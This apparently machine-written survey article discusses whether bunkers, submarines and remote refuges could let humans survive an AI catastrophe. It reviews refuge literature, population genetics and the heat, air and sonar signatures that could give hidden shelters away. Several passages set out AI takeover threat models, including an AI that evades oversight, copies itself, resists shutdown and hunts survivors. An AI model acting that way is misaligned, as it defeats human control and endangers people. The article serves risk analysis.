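# Bunkers, hibernation and remote colonies as ways for humans to survive an AI catastrophe

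## What a refuge is, and four kinds of machine-driven catastrophe

In the study of global catastrophes, a refuge is a place designed to keep people alive through a catastrophe and help recovery afterwards. A small academic literature has proposed refuges in mines, in submarines, on remote islands and in space, mostly for nuclear war, pandemics or asteroid impacts. Some writers have also asked whether people could survive a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) in such places, or in hibernation or frozen storage. That case is harder because an AI, unlike an asteroid, might still be running years later and might be searching for survivors.

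The definition is close to the one Beckstead (2015) adopted in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* Its second half matters as much as its first. Mount Weather, one of the US government's Cold War bunkers, was at first all-male. It might have kept its occupants alive through a nuclear strike, but they could not have restarted a population.

How well a refuge works depends largely on what it needs from outside. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, proposed "surface independence" as the highest standard, meaning that the refuge runs without air, water, food or energy from the surface. This rules out ordinary farming, and a sealed bunker with a power source will overheat unless its waste heat can escape into rock, groundwater or ice. A refuge can stay independent of the surface only for a limited time.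 Turchin and Green (2017), in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, give three to four months for today's military submarines and 10 to 100 years for a giant vessel that nobody has built.

Extinction is the death of every human, although some forecasting studies count fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. One example is a collapse from which civilization never recovers, which *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) explicitly includes.

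The difference matters for AI because taking control of people does not require killing many of them. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) gives a wartime example. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. Suppose an AI took over the world in a similar way and never gave up control, while 150 people sheltered in a sealed mine. When they came out thirty years later, healthy and well supplied, the AI would still run the planet. The refuge would have kept them alive but would not have averted the catastrophe, because humans would no longer control their future.

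### From fallout shelters to refuges for the species

Governments built the first large shelters for nuclear war. According to figures Beckstead collected, Switzerland had 300,000 communal bunkers, with room for its whole population of 7.6 million and a million more people. They held enough food and basic fuel for four and a half months. The United States spent billions of dollars on bunkers for its leaders. One of them, under the Greenbrier resort in West Virginia, was meant for members of Congress until a journalist exposed it in the early 1990s. These shelters were meant to protect citizens, or a government, during the blast and the early fallout. Jebari (2014) pointed out in *Existential Risks* that saving the species was never their explicit purpose.

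The economist Robin Hanson introduced that purpose in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007). The paper argued that a very large disaster might leave a population just above or just below the number humanity needs to continue, and that a few well-stocked refuges could then determine whether humanity survives. Hanson pictured secret rooms deep in a mine. Since a hundred people cannot run an industrial society, he suggested filling the rooms with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, together with the tools they find useful. *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007), in a passage that Beckstead quotes, argued that refuges on Earth might be more cost-effective than refuges in space. Matheny knew of no refuge that was self-sufficient, remote and permanently occupied.

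Jebari reached a similar design by applying an engineering principle. Engineers who expect a system to fail in ways they cannot foresee add independent barriers, each sufficient alone. An underground refuge would be such a barrier for humanity. Jebari wanted it staffed at all times, with crews rotating every year or so, because people who entered at the last minute could already be carrying a germ with a long incubation period. It would hold supplies for at least a few decades.

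### When a refuge makes a difference

Beckstead described building a refuge as a bet on three things: a global catastrophe occurs, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilization recover when people outside could not do so alone.

The last condition is the easiest to overlook. In 1979 the US Office of Technology Assessment estimated that an all-out nuclear war would kill 35 to 77% of Americans and 20 to 40% of Russians within thirty days. Tens of millions of people would still be alive outside any bunker, with most of the surviving farmers, tools and food. At the other extreme are what Beckstead called "overkill" scenarios, in which the people in the refuge die too. He included runaway AI among these scenarios. A refuge matters only in catastrophes that fall between these two extremes.

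Hanson's chapter gives a way to think about how wide that middle band is. Let *T* be the world's population, *S* the severity of a disaster (roughly, the deaths it would cause if there were no limit on how many people could die) and *D* the deaths it actually causes. If everyone is about equally vulnerable, *D* simply rises with *S* until it reaches *T*. Either many people survive or nobody does, and there is almost no chance of landing near the borderline. If people differ greatly in how exposed they are, Hanson proposed a softer relation:

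1/*D* = 1/*S* + 1/*T*

In Hanson's example, a disaster with a severity of ten times the world's population still leaves one person in eleven alive, and the number of survivors shrinks gradually as disasters get worse. When the frequency of disasters is roughly fitted to deaths in war, the yearly chance that fewer than a hundred people remain is one in 500,000, and the chance that no one remains is less than one in three million. A refuge could change the outcome in the cases between these two, where some people survive but fewer than a hundred. Hanson called the analysis crude, and the numbers are illustrative.

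The distinction also applies to AI, though there it weakens the case for refuges. The softer relation holds because distance, thick walls and stored food protect some people better than others. An AI that looked for survivors would target the better-protected people, pushing the world back towards the case in which everyone is equally vulnerable.

### How many people are enough

Hanson took one hundred survivors as the threshold because groups of about seventy people seem to have colonized both Polynesia and the New World. He called the figure somewhat arbitrary and said it applied only if the survivors were close together. If they were scattered across the Earth and unable to meet, many thousands might be needed. Matheny also used a figure of about a hundred founders and accepted that they would need thousands of years to repopulate the planet. Jebari gave a minimum of 80 but recommended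 about 150 people per shelter, because that is a common estimate of how many stable relationships one person can maintain.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, put the minimum population that could eventually revive the species much higher, at "a few thousand people", in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He did not derive that number in the article.

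Genetics explains why the estimates vary so widely. *Synergies between speciation and conservation science yield novel insights* (Wang and Yoder, 2025) describes a loop that conservation biologists call the extinction vortex. When a population becomes small, relatives have children together, so more of the children inherit the same harmful gene variant from both parents. Health and fertility fall, the population shrinks further, and the inbreeding gets worse.

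In the standard model, a population of *N* breeding adults loses a fraction 1/(2*N*) of its genetic variation in each generation. Over ten generations, a hundred breeders lose about 5% and ten breeders lose about 40%. So a hundred founders can do well if their numbers grow soon after the catastrophe. The danger is in staying small, as a group must if it cannot leave its bunker. The historical evidence also has a selection effect, because we know about the founders of Polynesia from their surviving descendants, while similar groups that died out are missing from the record.

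Stored genes could reduce the number of survivors needed. Hanson thought that a sperm bank might suffice, and that a robust technology for storing and implanting genes could lower the number further, perhaps to a single fertile woman. Jebari proposed keeping fertilized eggs in cold storage. But the next disaster could still wipe out a tiny population. RAND's study of AI and extinction, in a passage quoted by The Sociable, warned that even a viable group of survivors could face a high risk of extinction for this reason.

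A hundred people looks like the minimum under favourable conditions, and a few thousand looks like a safer target. Holding 3,000 people would take twenty of Jebari's shelters, and the groups would have to find one another afterwards. They could use the radio after a pandemic, but if a hostile AI were still listening, a call might reveal their location and get them killed.

### What remains after the catastrophe

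ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins list three routes from AI to global catastrophe. AI can make war more destructive or help it escalate; it can speed up the development of dangerous technologies such as engineered biology; or people can lose control of a highly capable system. The last route leads to AI takeover, in which AI systems acting against their developers' intentions gain effectively all power.

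Researchers at the AI company Anthropic said publicly in September 2026 that AI might kill off humanity within a decade. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes the feared scenario, in which an AI system evades oversight, copies itself and resists being shut down. In an earlier survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, between 38 and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or an equally bad outcome. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, AI systems at the time could not cause such a loss of control, but Axios points to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

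For people in a refuge, the cause of a catastrophe matters less than the dangers that remain afterward. An *AI-assisted disaster* is a war, pandemic or similar disaster that AI helps to cause, after which no hostile AI remains. One example is a pandemic caused by a virus that a terrorist group designed with an AI's help. Survivors would face the germs, fallout or hunger that refuge designers have always planned for, so the older literature applies almost unchanged.

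A *searching system* is a hostile AI that outlasts the catastrophe and looks for survivors. Vermeer explains why an AI trying to cause human extinction would have to become one. Even a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality would miss communities that had isolated themselves, so the AI would need to infect or kill those communities by some other means after society had begun to collapse.

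An *indifferent system* also outlasts the catastrophe but does not look for survivors, though it may still kill them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give the example of an AI that modifies the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own ends, with human extinction as a side effect. This could happen through industrial expansion, in which an AI's factories and power supply grow rapidly until the planet is uninhabitable.

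A *failing system* is a hostile AI that stops working some time after the catastrophe because the people and industry it needed are gone. Computers need electricity and spare parts, and at present people supply both. Vermeer therefore lists the ability to operate without humans as one of four things an AI would need to wipe them out. An AI that attacked before it had this ability might do enormous damage and then stop working.

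These conditions can change. A system that searches for survivors may turn out to be failing, and an indifferent system might start searching if survivors got in its way.

### Why hiding is a special problem

Hiding is a refuge's main task only if an AI system is searching for people. After an AI-assisted disaster, nobody is hunting survivors, except perhaps hungry neighbours. With an indifferent system, concealment may prevent an unlucky encounter, but it doesn't protect against a poisoned or overheated atmosphere. Survival then depends on how long the refuge can do without the surface and whether the surface ever becomes livable again. A failing system may keep searching until it stops working, so people must stay hidden until then.

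The longer a refuge has to stay hidden, the more likely it is to be found. If a searcher has a 1% chance each year of finding a particular refuge, it has a 90% chance of staying hidden for ten years, a 37% chance for a century, and less than a 1% chance for five centuries. Nobody knows the real rate, and it may change over time, but if it stays above some fixed level above zero, discovery eventually becomes almost certain. The occupants would also have to suppress every signature, or anything that could reveal the refuge, such as heat, sound, exhaust air, radio signals, or the purchase orders for the bunker.

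Published designs include secrecy mainly as protection against other people. Hanson worried about desperate survivors looting the stores. Jebari wanted the location to be a state secret so that crowds, some of them infected, would not force their way in, and Baum and colleagues list secrecy as protection from outsiders after the catastrophe. Turchin and Green come closest to addressing the harder problem of hiding from a threat that searches for survivors. They observe that submarines are "optimized for hiding", a feature they consider less important in natural catastrophes. Later work has mostly kept to threats that do not search. The working group behind *Help us make civilizational refuges happen* recommended refuges against "non-agentic" risks, those with no agent behind them. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which places on Earth are most resilient, covers seven hazards, from nuclear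 war to geomagnetic storms, but not AI takeover.

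## Underground refuges and private bunkers

The two main academic designs for an underground refuge come from Jebari and from Baum and colleagues. Jebari began with old mines, natural caves, and large disused government shelters in Europe and the United States. A good site would have clean groundwater and few earthquakes. It would also be far from cities, because nuclear weapons would hit them and hostile groups might form there after a collapse. Survivors would later have to farm nearby, which requires rich soil and a mild climate, but Jebari acknowledged that such land is rarely far from other people.

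The shelter would house about 150 people at a time, aged 18 to 40. The state would draft them at random, much as American courts draft jurors, compensate them for lost income, and quarantine them for a few weeks before they went in. A small crew of engineers, doctors, psychologists and horticulturalists would run the shelter. Jebari estimated its cost by comparing it with an Ohio-class submarine, which has a nuclear reactor and a crew of 155 and costs about $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, the shelter would cost far less than a colony on the Moon.

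Jebari wanted the refuge's location to be secret, but the draft would make that difficult. If 150 new people arrive every year, 1,500 will have lived in the refuge after ten years, and most of them will have gone home. Their memories, travel records and phone data would all point to its location. That hardly matters in a pandemic, but it may be the weakest part of the design against an AI searching for the refuge. A crew that never rotated would leave fewer traces, though Jebari doubted that anyone would agree to spend a whole life underground.

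### Food, power and endurance

Baum and colleagues consider three sources of food for a refuge cut off from the surface: a stockpile, crops grown under lamps, and food made chemically, which takes less energy than growing it but may be unpleasant to eat. Jebari favours combining fish tanks with hydroponics, which is growing crops in water without soil.

Baum and colleagues warn that a stockpile could take up much of the refuge's space, though the volume looks manageable in a mine. At 600 grams of dry food per person a day, 150 people would eat about 1,000 tonnes in thirty years, which would fill roughly two-thirds of an Olympic swimming pool. Spoilage is probably the greater problem, since few foods stay nutritious for that long. According to Beckstead, existing government and private shelters generally hold no more than about a year of food, although one American builder, Radius Engineering,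 advertised models that would support occupants for up to five years.

Growing food indoors takes a lot of electricity, so Jebari ruled out diesel generators as the main supply and proposed a small nuclear reactor. One design, the Toshiba 4S, would run for its thirty-year life without refuelling. A refuge with one such reactor could therefore feed itself for about thirty years at most, unless the occupants had a second reactor or could safely return to the surface for power.

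The occupants might stop coping before the machinery broke down. Jebari cites Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona where a small crew lived on a restricted diet while the oxygen level fell. The crew suffered depression and split into factions. Jebari's remedies include indoor gardens, exercise, useful work and plenty of room, partly because the population would grow during a long stay. Psychologists could also study the yearly crews to learn what goes wrong in practice. This evidence would be limited, because a crew that expects to go home in a few months may behave quite differently from one whose relatives have just died outside.

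People inside must also decide when to close the door and when to open it. Jebari suggested a temporary lock triggered by a sign of global catastrophe, perhaps a dramatic fall in the stock market, and possibly a majority vote before anyone could leave. A market crash would be a poor alarm for an AI takeover, which might well begin during a boom. Baum and colleagues want the occupants to monitor the outside world to judge when to come out. Listening to the radio would not reveal the refuge, but silence could mean either that the AI had stopped working or that it didn't use radio.

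### Where Beckstead placed runaway AI

Beckstead applied his conditions for a useful refuge to the catastrophes that other writers had proposed. The table gives the resulting groups.

| Type of catastrophe | Beckstead's examples | What a refuge would add |
|---|---|---|
| Overkill | Runaway AI, alien invasion, self-replicating nanotechnology | Little, because the occupants die too |
| Underkill | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Little, because enough people survive outside |
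| Lasting environmental damage | Climate change, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts | Little, because the damage outlasts the refuge |
| Intense destruction | Engineered pandemics, cobalt bombs (nuclear weapons that spread long-lived fallout) | A great deal if the occupants are the only survivors, which Beckstead doubted |
| Global food crisis | Supervolcanoes, asteroid impacts, nuclear winter | Perhaps a food store that nobody else can reach |
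| Social collapse | Extremely severe pandemics or wars | Perhaps a group with skills, supplies and the ability to work together |

Beckstead thought refuges were most promising for food crises and social collapse, but he was doubtful even about these cases. A refuge would hold a tiny share of the world's food. Its advantage would be that outsiders could neither seize the food nor demand an equal share, but an armed group that took over a grain elevator might also be able to keep its food from others. Plenty of farmers and hunters would survive a social collapse, but a refuge might still help because its people would already be together and organized, while other survivors would be scattered.

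Beckstead wrote that hostile forces as powerful as a runaway AI "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". This is true only if the AI is powerful enough to find and break into a refuge, is still running when it gets there, and is interested in the people inside.

An AI that had already defeated the world's armies could presumably break into a mine, perhaps with drones like those used against bunkers in one published scenario. It might not even have to go in, since it could block the air shafts and cooling outlets and wait. But it would first have to find the mine where 150 people were hiding, and being able to destroy any known target would not guarantee that it could. Beckstead did not discuss this problem.

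The other two assumptions do not hold in some of the cases that matter here. A failing system might stop before it had searched every mountain, and people with thirty years of supplies could then outlast it. An indifferent system belongs in the table's row for lasting environmental damage, because its damage to the surface may last longer than a refuge's supplies.

If terrorists used AI to design a virus, the result would be an engineered pandemic, one of the two cases in which Beckstead thought people in a refuge might conceivably be the only survivors. He still considered this unlikely, because more than a hundred largely uncontacted peoples live in isolation and an attacker would have to make a special effort to infect them, for instance by spraying the virus from aircraft. He accepted, however, that people in a refuge might be the only survivors able to rebuild an advanced technological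 society.

In such a pandemic, a refuge might not need to be underground. Baum and the geographer Vanessa Adams studied China and Western Australia during the first two years of COVID-19 and concluded that both had been successful refuges, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022). Closed borders can keep out a virus, but they would not hide either place from a hostile AI.

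Beckstead's verdict is therefore sound for a capable system that is searching for people, but it has little bearing on the other cases. Later writers have sometimes dropped his "probably". The pseudonymous essayist A. Nobody, writing about billionaires' bunkers, wrote that an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can match people at most intellectual work) would eliminate humanity with "absolute certainty" if it saw people as an obstacle. That conclusion follows only if the system aims to kill everyone, keeps running and can find them all.

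### Refuges against disasters nobody has foreseen

Jebari proposed refuges as protection against what he called black swan extinction events, which nobody has foreseen and to which nobody can assign a probability. The engineering approach behind the design suits such events because it works whatever the cause. For example, engineers limit a bridge that can carry 100 tons to loads of 50 or 10. A medieval fortress had a moat, high walls, defenders with boiling oil and sometimes a secret escape route, so the people inside still had some protection if an enemy crossed the moat.

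Beckstead replied that the known catastrophes are evidence about the unknown ones. Almost none of the known ones would leave people in a refuge as the only survivors of a period of intense destruction. They kill too many people for a refuge to help, or too few for it to matter, or they do their damage through hunger and social breakdown. He saw no reason to expect unforeseen disasters to be different. He guessed that money would do more good if spent on biosecurity, nuclear security, or ways of producing food quickly in a crisis.

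The disagreement depends on whether the known catastrophes are a fair sample of all possible ones. They are the ones people have imagined, and Jebari is concerned with the rest. But Beckstead's reasons are fairly general. A refuge would be decisive only if a disaster killed everyone else, including people in very remote places, yet could not reach people behind rock and filters. Few disasters of any kind would meet both conditions. Jebari later made a more modest case for refuges at a 2017 workshop in Gothenburg, which *Islands as refuges for surviving* mentions. He argued that they would help to pass on culture and give scattered survivors a place to gather, even if many people survived elsewhere.

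Rock and distance each protect a refuge from fallout, whether or not its location is secret. Against a hostile AI that is searching for the refuge, both depend on secrecy, because an AI that knows the location can travel there and drill.

### What gives a bunker away

Heat is the hardest signature to suppress, because all the energy used in a refuge eventually becomes heat. A resting person gives off about 100 watts. MineARC's *Controlling Temperature in a Refuge Chamber*, a guide from a manufacturer of mine shelters, uses a figure of 117 watts, of which 80 warm the surroundings directly and 37 leave the body through evaporating moisture.

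Emergency shelters in coal mines provide practical experience with the build-up of heat and humidity underground. American rules require these shelters to support people for 96 hours while the apparent temperature, which combines heat and humidity, stays below 35 °C, according to *Analysis of Heat Loss Mechanisms for Mobile Tent-Type Refuge Alternatives* (2016). *Prediction of human core temperature rise and moisture loss in refuge alternatives* (Klein, Yantek and colleagues, 2017) describes this build-up as a major concern even for stays this short. Jebari's refuge would have to control heat and humidity for decades.

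A refuge for 150 people would have to get rid of roughly 195 kilowatts of heat if everyone ate stored food. Their bodies would produce 15 kilowatts, and a reactor would produce the other 180. This assumes that lights, pumps, kitchens and the equipment that makes oxygen from water use 400 watts per person, or 60 kilowatts of electricity, and that the reactor turns only about a third of its heat into electricity.

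Growing the food would take far more power. A person's diet supplies roughly 100 watts, the same as the body gives off. If lamps and crops together turn 1% of the electricity into edible calories, which is a rough assumption, each person needs 10 kilowatts of lamps. The refuge would use about 1.56 megawatts of electricity and release about 4.7 megawatts of heat.

Some of that heat can pass into the surrounding rock. For a long tunnel, the steady flow per metre is

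*q* = 2π*k*Δ*T* / arccosh(*d*/*r*)

where *k* is the thermal conductivity of the rock, Δ*T* is how much warmer the tunnel is than the undisturbed rock, *d* is its depth and *r* its radius. Take a tunnel 5.6 metres wide and 120 metres down, 10 °C warmer than rock with a conductivity of 2.1 watts per metre per degree. It loses about 30 watts per metre. The alternative is to warm a stream or groundwater.

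| | Stored food | Food grown under lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 60 kilowatts | 1.56 megawatts |
| Total heat | about 195 kilowatts | about 4.7 megawatts |
| Tunnel length needed to lose it through rock | about 6.6 km | about 158 km |
| Or: warming of a stream carrying 100 litres a second | about 0.5 °C | about 11 °C |

The rock would absorb more than this in the first decades, while it was still cold, so the real tunnels could be shorter, but the difference between the two columns would remain. A refuge that lives on stored food could hide its heat quite well. The heat would take many decades to reach the surface from a depth of 120 metres, and it would add less than 0.1 watts per square metre there, about as much as the natural flow from the Earth's interior. A refuge that grows its own food could stay closed for longer, but a stream that suddenly becomes 11 °C warmer is easy to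 spot with a thermal camera. A refuge that produces food chemically would probably fall in between.

Digging tunnels to hide the heat creates another signature. A new tunnel of this width and 6.6 kilometres long produces about 160,000 cubic metres of rock, and satellites could photograph the spoil heap years before any catastrophe. Using an old mine avoids the digging, but old mines appear on maps.

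Drawing air from outside involves a similar trade-off. The refuge needs less power because it doesn't have to make oxygen, but the air it releases could reveal its location. At 0.3 cubic metres per person per minute, a typical figure for mine shelters, 150 people would need 45 cubic metres a minute. The air leaving the refuge would be warm and damp, with roughly three times as much carbon dioxide as the air outside, and could form a visible plume in cold weather. South Korean soldiers found the first North Korean tunnel under the border in November 1974 after a patrol noticed steam rising from the ground.

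### How long secret sites stay secret

The congressional bunker under the Greenbrier resort is the best-known example of a refuge that relied on secrecy. Built around 1960, it stayed hidden from the public for about three decades, until a journalist revealed it (in 1993, according to Beckstead). A hostile AI might have satellites, which the journalist lacked, and far more access to government files.

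The case is only weak evidence that secret bunkers always come to light. Beckstead points out that there may be others still unexposed. The full extent of the American bunker network is unknown, and one report he cites suggests that even members of Congress could not get all the details of the plans. Because the known cases are the ones where secrecy failed, a discovery rate calculated from them would be too high by an unknown amount.

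States can find deep sites when they look hard for them. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran had told international inspectors about it only days earlier, and the plant was not yet finished. A refuge might be harder to find, because an enrichment plant is a large industrial site and intelligence agencies had strong reasons to watch Iran. An AI searching for survivors might have to examine every mine and cave on Earth without knowing whether anyone was there. But it would have far more time, and most of the human activity that could mask a refuge would be gone.

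A hostile AI might also have access to a bunker's planning documents. Such documents revealed the underground shelter at the Hawaiian estate of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, even though construction workers had signed strict non-disclosure agreements and could lose their jobs for mentioning the project on social media. *THE BUNKER CLASS* (Stacy, 2026) cites reporting by Wired, which obtained the documents. They describe a shelter of about 5,000 square feet (460 square metres) with its own energy and food supplies and a metal door filled with concrete. The investor Peter Thiel's plan for a partly buried property at Wanaka in New Zealand also became public. Exame's *Como os bilionários da tecnologia estão se preparando* (2026) reports that it was never built because the local authorities refused permission in 2022 to protect the landscape.

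Commercial bunkers are even easier to find. Exame describes a site in South Dakota where the company Vivos offers 575 bunkers about 120 metres apart, each for 10 to 24 people. Together they could hold well over 5,000 people, more than most estimates of the number needed for a viable population. But anyone who found one bunker would find them all, which exposes them to common-cause failure.

A refuge could leave fewer records if its builders paid cash, did the work themselves and stayed offline. Such a project would probably be small, and its builders would struggle to buy a nuclear reactor that way. The occupants would therefore depend on stored food and limited power, and would have to come out sooner.

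### Bunkers that people link to AI

Reports that AI developers are building bunkers against their own technology have become common, but there is little evidence for most of them. The most famous concerns Ilya Sutskever, who reportedly told colleagues in 2023, when he was chief scientist of OpenAI, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI."

The remark comes from journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. In an excerpt that Slashdot reproduced, Sutskever was explaining a plan to new researchers and began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker", but one of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. Hao attributes the exchange to a researcher who was present. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, asked Sutskever and OpenAI for comment outside normal working hours and received no reply.

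There is testimony that he said it, but none of these accounts mentions a site, a budget or any construction. His stated reason was that governments would badly want the technology and its creators would need protection. He added that going into the bunker would be optional. The bunker he had in mind would have had to protect a few scientists from other people during a political crisis rather than preserve the species.

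Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told The New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks and land in California that he could fly to. Harrison Dupré, in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, presents these as supplies for a disaster caused by AI. The quotation does not mention AI, and the items fit other dangers better. Potassium iodide protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, and antibiotics treat bacterial infections. Zuckerberg has called his underground space a "little shelter", and the planning documents do not link it to AI.

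James Norris is an entrepreneur who campaigns for AI safety. He expects uncontrolled AI development to lead to human extinction and has built what he calls a "survival sanctuary" at an undisclosed location in Southeast Asia, according to Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?*, which summarizes a Business Insider article by Rob Price. Price also interviewed people who want shelters with filtered air to protect them from germs made with AI's help.

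Norris sells help with similar shelters, but he promises less in his announcements than the news coverage might suggest. In *Introducing Survival Sanctuaries*, he describes an attempt to "back up" part of civilization in case of "non-extinction level catastrophes". Each shelter would suit a particular client and contain what a small community needs to restart. All profits would fund work on existential safety. He used almost the same text in *Introducing Bunker in Paradise* under a different project name. Neither announcement includes a design, a capacity or how long the supplies would last. The existence, region and owner of Norris's own sanctuary are public, though its exact location may be secret.

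The refuge project within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, was more explicit about what it left out. It focused on "non-agentic" risks, which exclude a system that searches for people in hiding. Three people worked on the project part-time and were looking for technical help and someone to lead it. In the online discussion, one participant asked how often a bunker would need to be well hidden, for example if automated weapons were seeking out targets in a world war. They suggested keeping some later bunkers very secret but argued strongly against doing so with the first one.

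Naomi Corbi, an executive at the American bunker company SAFE, told Newsweek that AI now comes up much more often in talks with clients, according to Vesti.bg's *ИИ, войни и масови безредици*. Clients often name three or four fears in one conversation, including Iran, the power grid, cyberattacks and another pandemic. Sellers have an interest in reporting strong demand, but their accounts suggest that most buyers want general protection from disorder. An ordinary bunker can provide some of that for a few months.

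The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff says the founder of a successful social media platform told him he was deleting all his traces from the internet and avoiding negative posts about AI, because he feared a future system would hold such things against him. Rushkoff says he replied that an all-knowing intelligence would hardly need posts to work out what the founder thought. The story, which appears in Abgottspon (2026), *I miliardari della tecnologia costruiscono bunker, per paura delle loro stesse creazioni*, is hearsay about an unnamed man.

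## Nuclear submarines

Submarines are the only proposed refuge already built to stay hidden. A ballistic missile submarine stays at sea with long-range nuclear missiles, and it has to survive a nuclear war alone and undetected so that it can retaliate even if an enemy destroys everything on land. Turchin and Green proposed using these submarines, or new vessels derived from them, to protect a small group who could later rebuild civilization.

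The main example was the US Navy's Ohio class. These submarines were the largest in the American fleet, with a crew of 155, special hatches for loading supplies quickly and a planned fifteen years between major overhauls. Attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, are smaller and usually have less endurance. The navy planned to start retiring the Ohios in 2029, so a refuge project might get one for much less than a new submarine would cost.

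Submarines avoid the cooling problem that limits bunkers because they can release heat into the sea. Rock gets about 25 °C hotter with each kilometre of depth, which makes bunkers deeper than a kilometre very difficult, while the oceans average about 6 °C. Growing food for 150 people produces about 4.7 megawatts of heat, enough to noticeably warm a stream. A submarine moving at four knots passes through about 270 cubic metres of water every second, so the same heat would warm that water by less than a hundredth of a degree.

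### What runs out first

Turchin and Green put the reactor life of an Ohio-class submarine at 15 to 20 years between refuellings, and expected 40 to 50 years from its successor, the Columbia class. The reactor therefore does not limit how long a submarine could serve as a refuge.

Food limits the length of an ordinary patrol, but a submarine used as a refuge could carry much more of it. Each Ohio-class submarine carried 24 missiles of 59 tonnes each, or 1,416 tonnes in all. If the navy replaced them with the same weight of supplies, and each person used 5 kilograms a day of food, medicine, clothing and spare parts, the crew of 155 could last about five years. If they used only 600 grams of dry rice each a day, the supplies would last about forty years.

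The hull would probably fail long before that. Seaweed and barnacles grow on it and salt water corrodes it, and both problems can be fixed only in a dock. Turchin and Green thought a submarine could remain viable for at most five years without an overhaul in port. Crews also remove carbon dioxide from the air with chemicals that they cannot reuse, although newer methods may avoid this. Any machine on board can also break in a way that the crew can't fix with the spare parts they have.

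Turchin and Green suggested keeping the submarine still in deep water near its port to reduce wear, and surfacing after the catastrophe. This makes sense after an asteroid impact, but the water near a naval base is one of the worst places to wait if an AI is searching for survivors.

### From existing boats to an "ark"

The proposal runs from small changes to existing boats up to vessels that nobody has built.

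| Stage | Time without the surface | People | Cost | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing military submarines | 3–4 months | about 1,000 | none | now (2017) |
| The same boats with more women, seeds, books and tools | 4 months | about 1,000 | $1–100 million | 2020 |
| One retired submarine, converted | 6 months | 100–300 | about $1 billion | 2025 |
| One new submarine designed as a refuge | 2 years or more | 200–500 | $2 billion | 2030 |
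| One very large "ark" | 10–100 years | 2,000–5,000 | $20 billion | 2040 |
| About ten special refuge submarines | 2 years or more | 2,000–5,000 | $100 billion | 2040 |
| The same fleet, with a port island for each boat | 50 years | 2,000–5,000 | $200 billion | 2040–2050 |

A last stage, after 2050, would carry frozen embryos and might last for centuries.

Turchin and Green called the figures preliminary, and some do not match the text. In the text, they write that the ark might cost as much as $100 billion. The table lists six months for the converted boat, but their missile calculation gives it enough food for five years. The $2 billion cost of a new refuge also seems low compared with the $6 billion they quote for one Columbia-class boat. The costs are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

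The converted submarine would give up much of its ability to hide. Turchin and Green wanted to paint it yellow, perhaps sail it under the UN flag, and have it send out a constant acoustic signal so that navies would not mistake it for a warship. The crew could switch the signal off, but the project would use submarines that navies had retired, sometimes because they had become too noisy. Suggestions for raising money included selling tickets and making a reality television show. These plans are reasonable for a refuge from pandemics or impacts, but they would help an AI identify the submarine.

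### Who is at sea

Turchin and Green counted 130 to 150 active nuclear submarines and guessed that 35 to 70 were at sea at any moment, although their table allows for only ten. Navies keep deployments secret, so the number at sea is still a guess in 2026. At about 130 people per boat, 35 to 70 submarines would carry 4,500 to 9,000 people, which is enough for a viable population on most estimates. But they would be nearly all male, scattered across several oceans and serving rival states.

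The shortage of women matters more than the headcount suggests. Geneticists calculate an effective population size, which for *M* men and *F* women is

*N*ₑ = 4*MF* / (*M* + *F*)

A crew of 150 men and five women has an effective population size of about 19. If its effective size stayed at that level, the group would lose about 23% of its genetic variation in ten generations, compared with about 3% for a crew of 155 with roughly equal numbers of men and women.

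The US Navy opened submarines to women in 2010 and had chosen 50 female crew members for the Ohio class by 2016. Each boat has two crews that take turns, so only a few of these women would have been on any one boat. In September 2024 the navy commissioned the USS New Jersey, its first submarine designed for a mixed crew, but women remain a small minority of submariners. Making half of each crew female is probably the cheapest improvement to the proposal. Using several boats would also help. Turchin and Green cite a rule of thumb that a species needs 50 breeding individuals to survive a bottleneck and 500 to stay adaptable, and 500 people would fill more than three Ohio-class boats.

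### How searchers find a submarine

A submarine's most important signature is sound, which travels far in water and comes constantly from the propeller and the machinery that turns reactor heat into motion. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, a study of American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines, Stefanick (2025) expects sound to remain the most important signature for the next twenty years. Passive sonar listens for this sound, but it gives only the submarine's direction and, at best, an uncertain distance. Modern boats are so quiet that a British and a French missile submarine, HMS Vanguard and Le Triomphant, collided in the Atlantic in 2009. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. It can find quieter boats, but a submarine can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can detect the echo, which gives the crew time to leave.

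A missile submarine also leaves a turbulent wake and disturbs the temperature layers of the sea, though it affects the surface much less if it moves slowly and stays deep. Its steel hull, about 170 metres long, distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and the different metals in the hull produce electric fields. Neither effect depends on speed or depth, but both are weak, and instruments can detect them only from nearby. Radar satellites can sometimes detect effects on the sea surface, but Stefanick found no evidence that they can reliably track a deep, slow boat.

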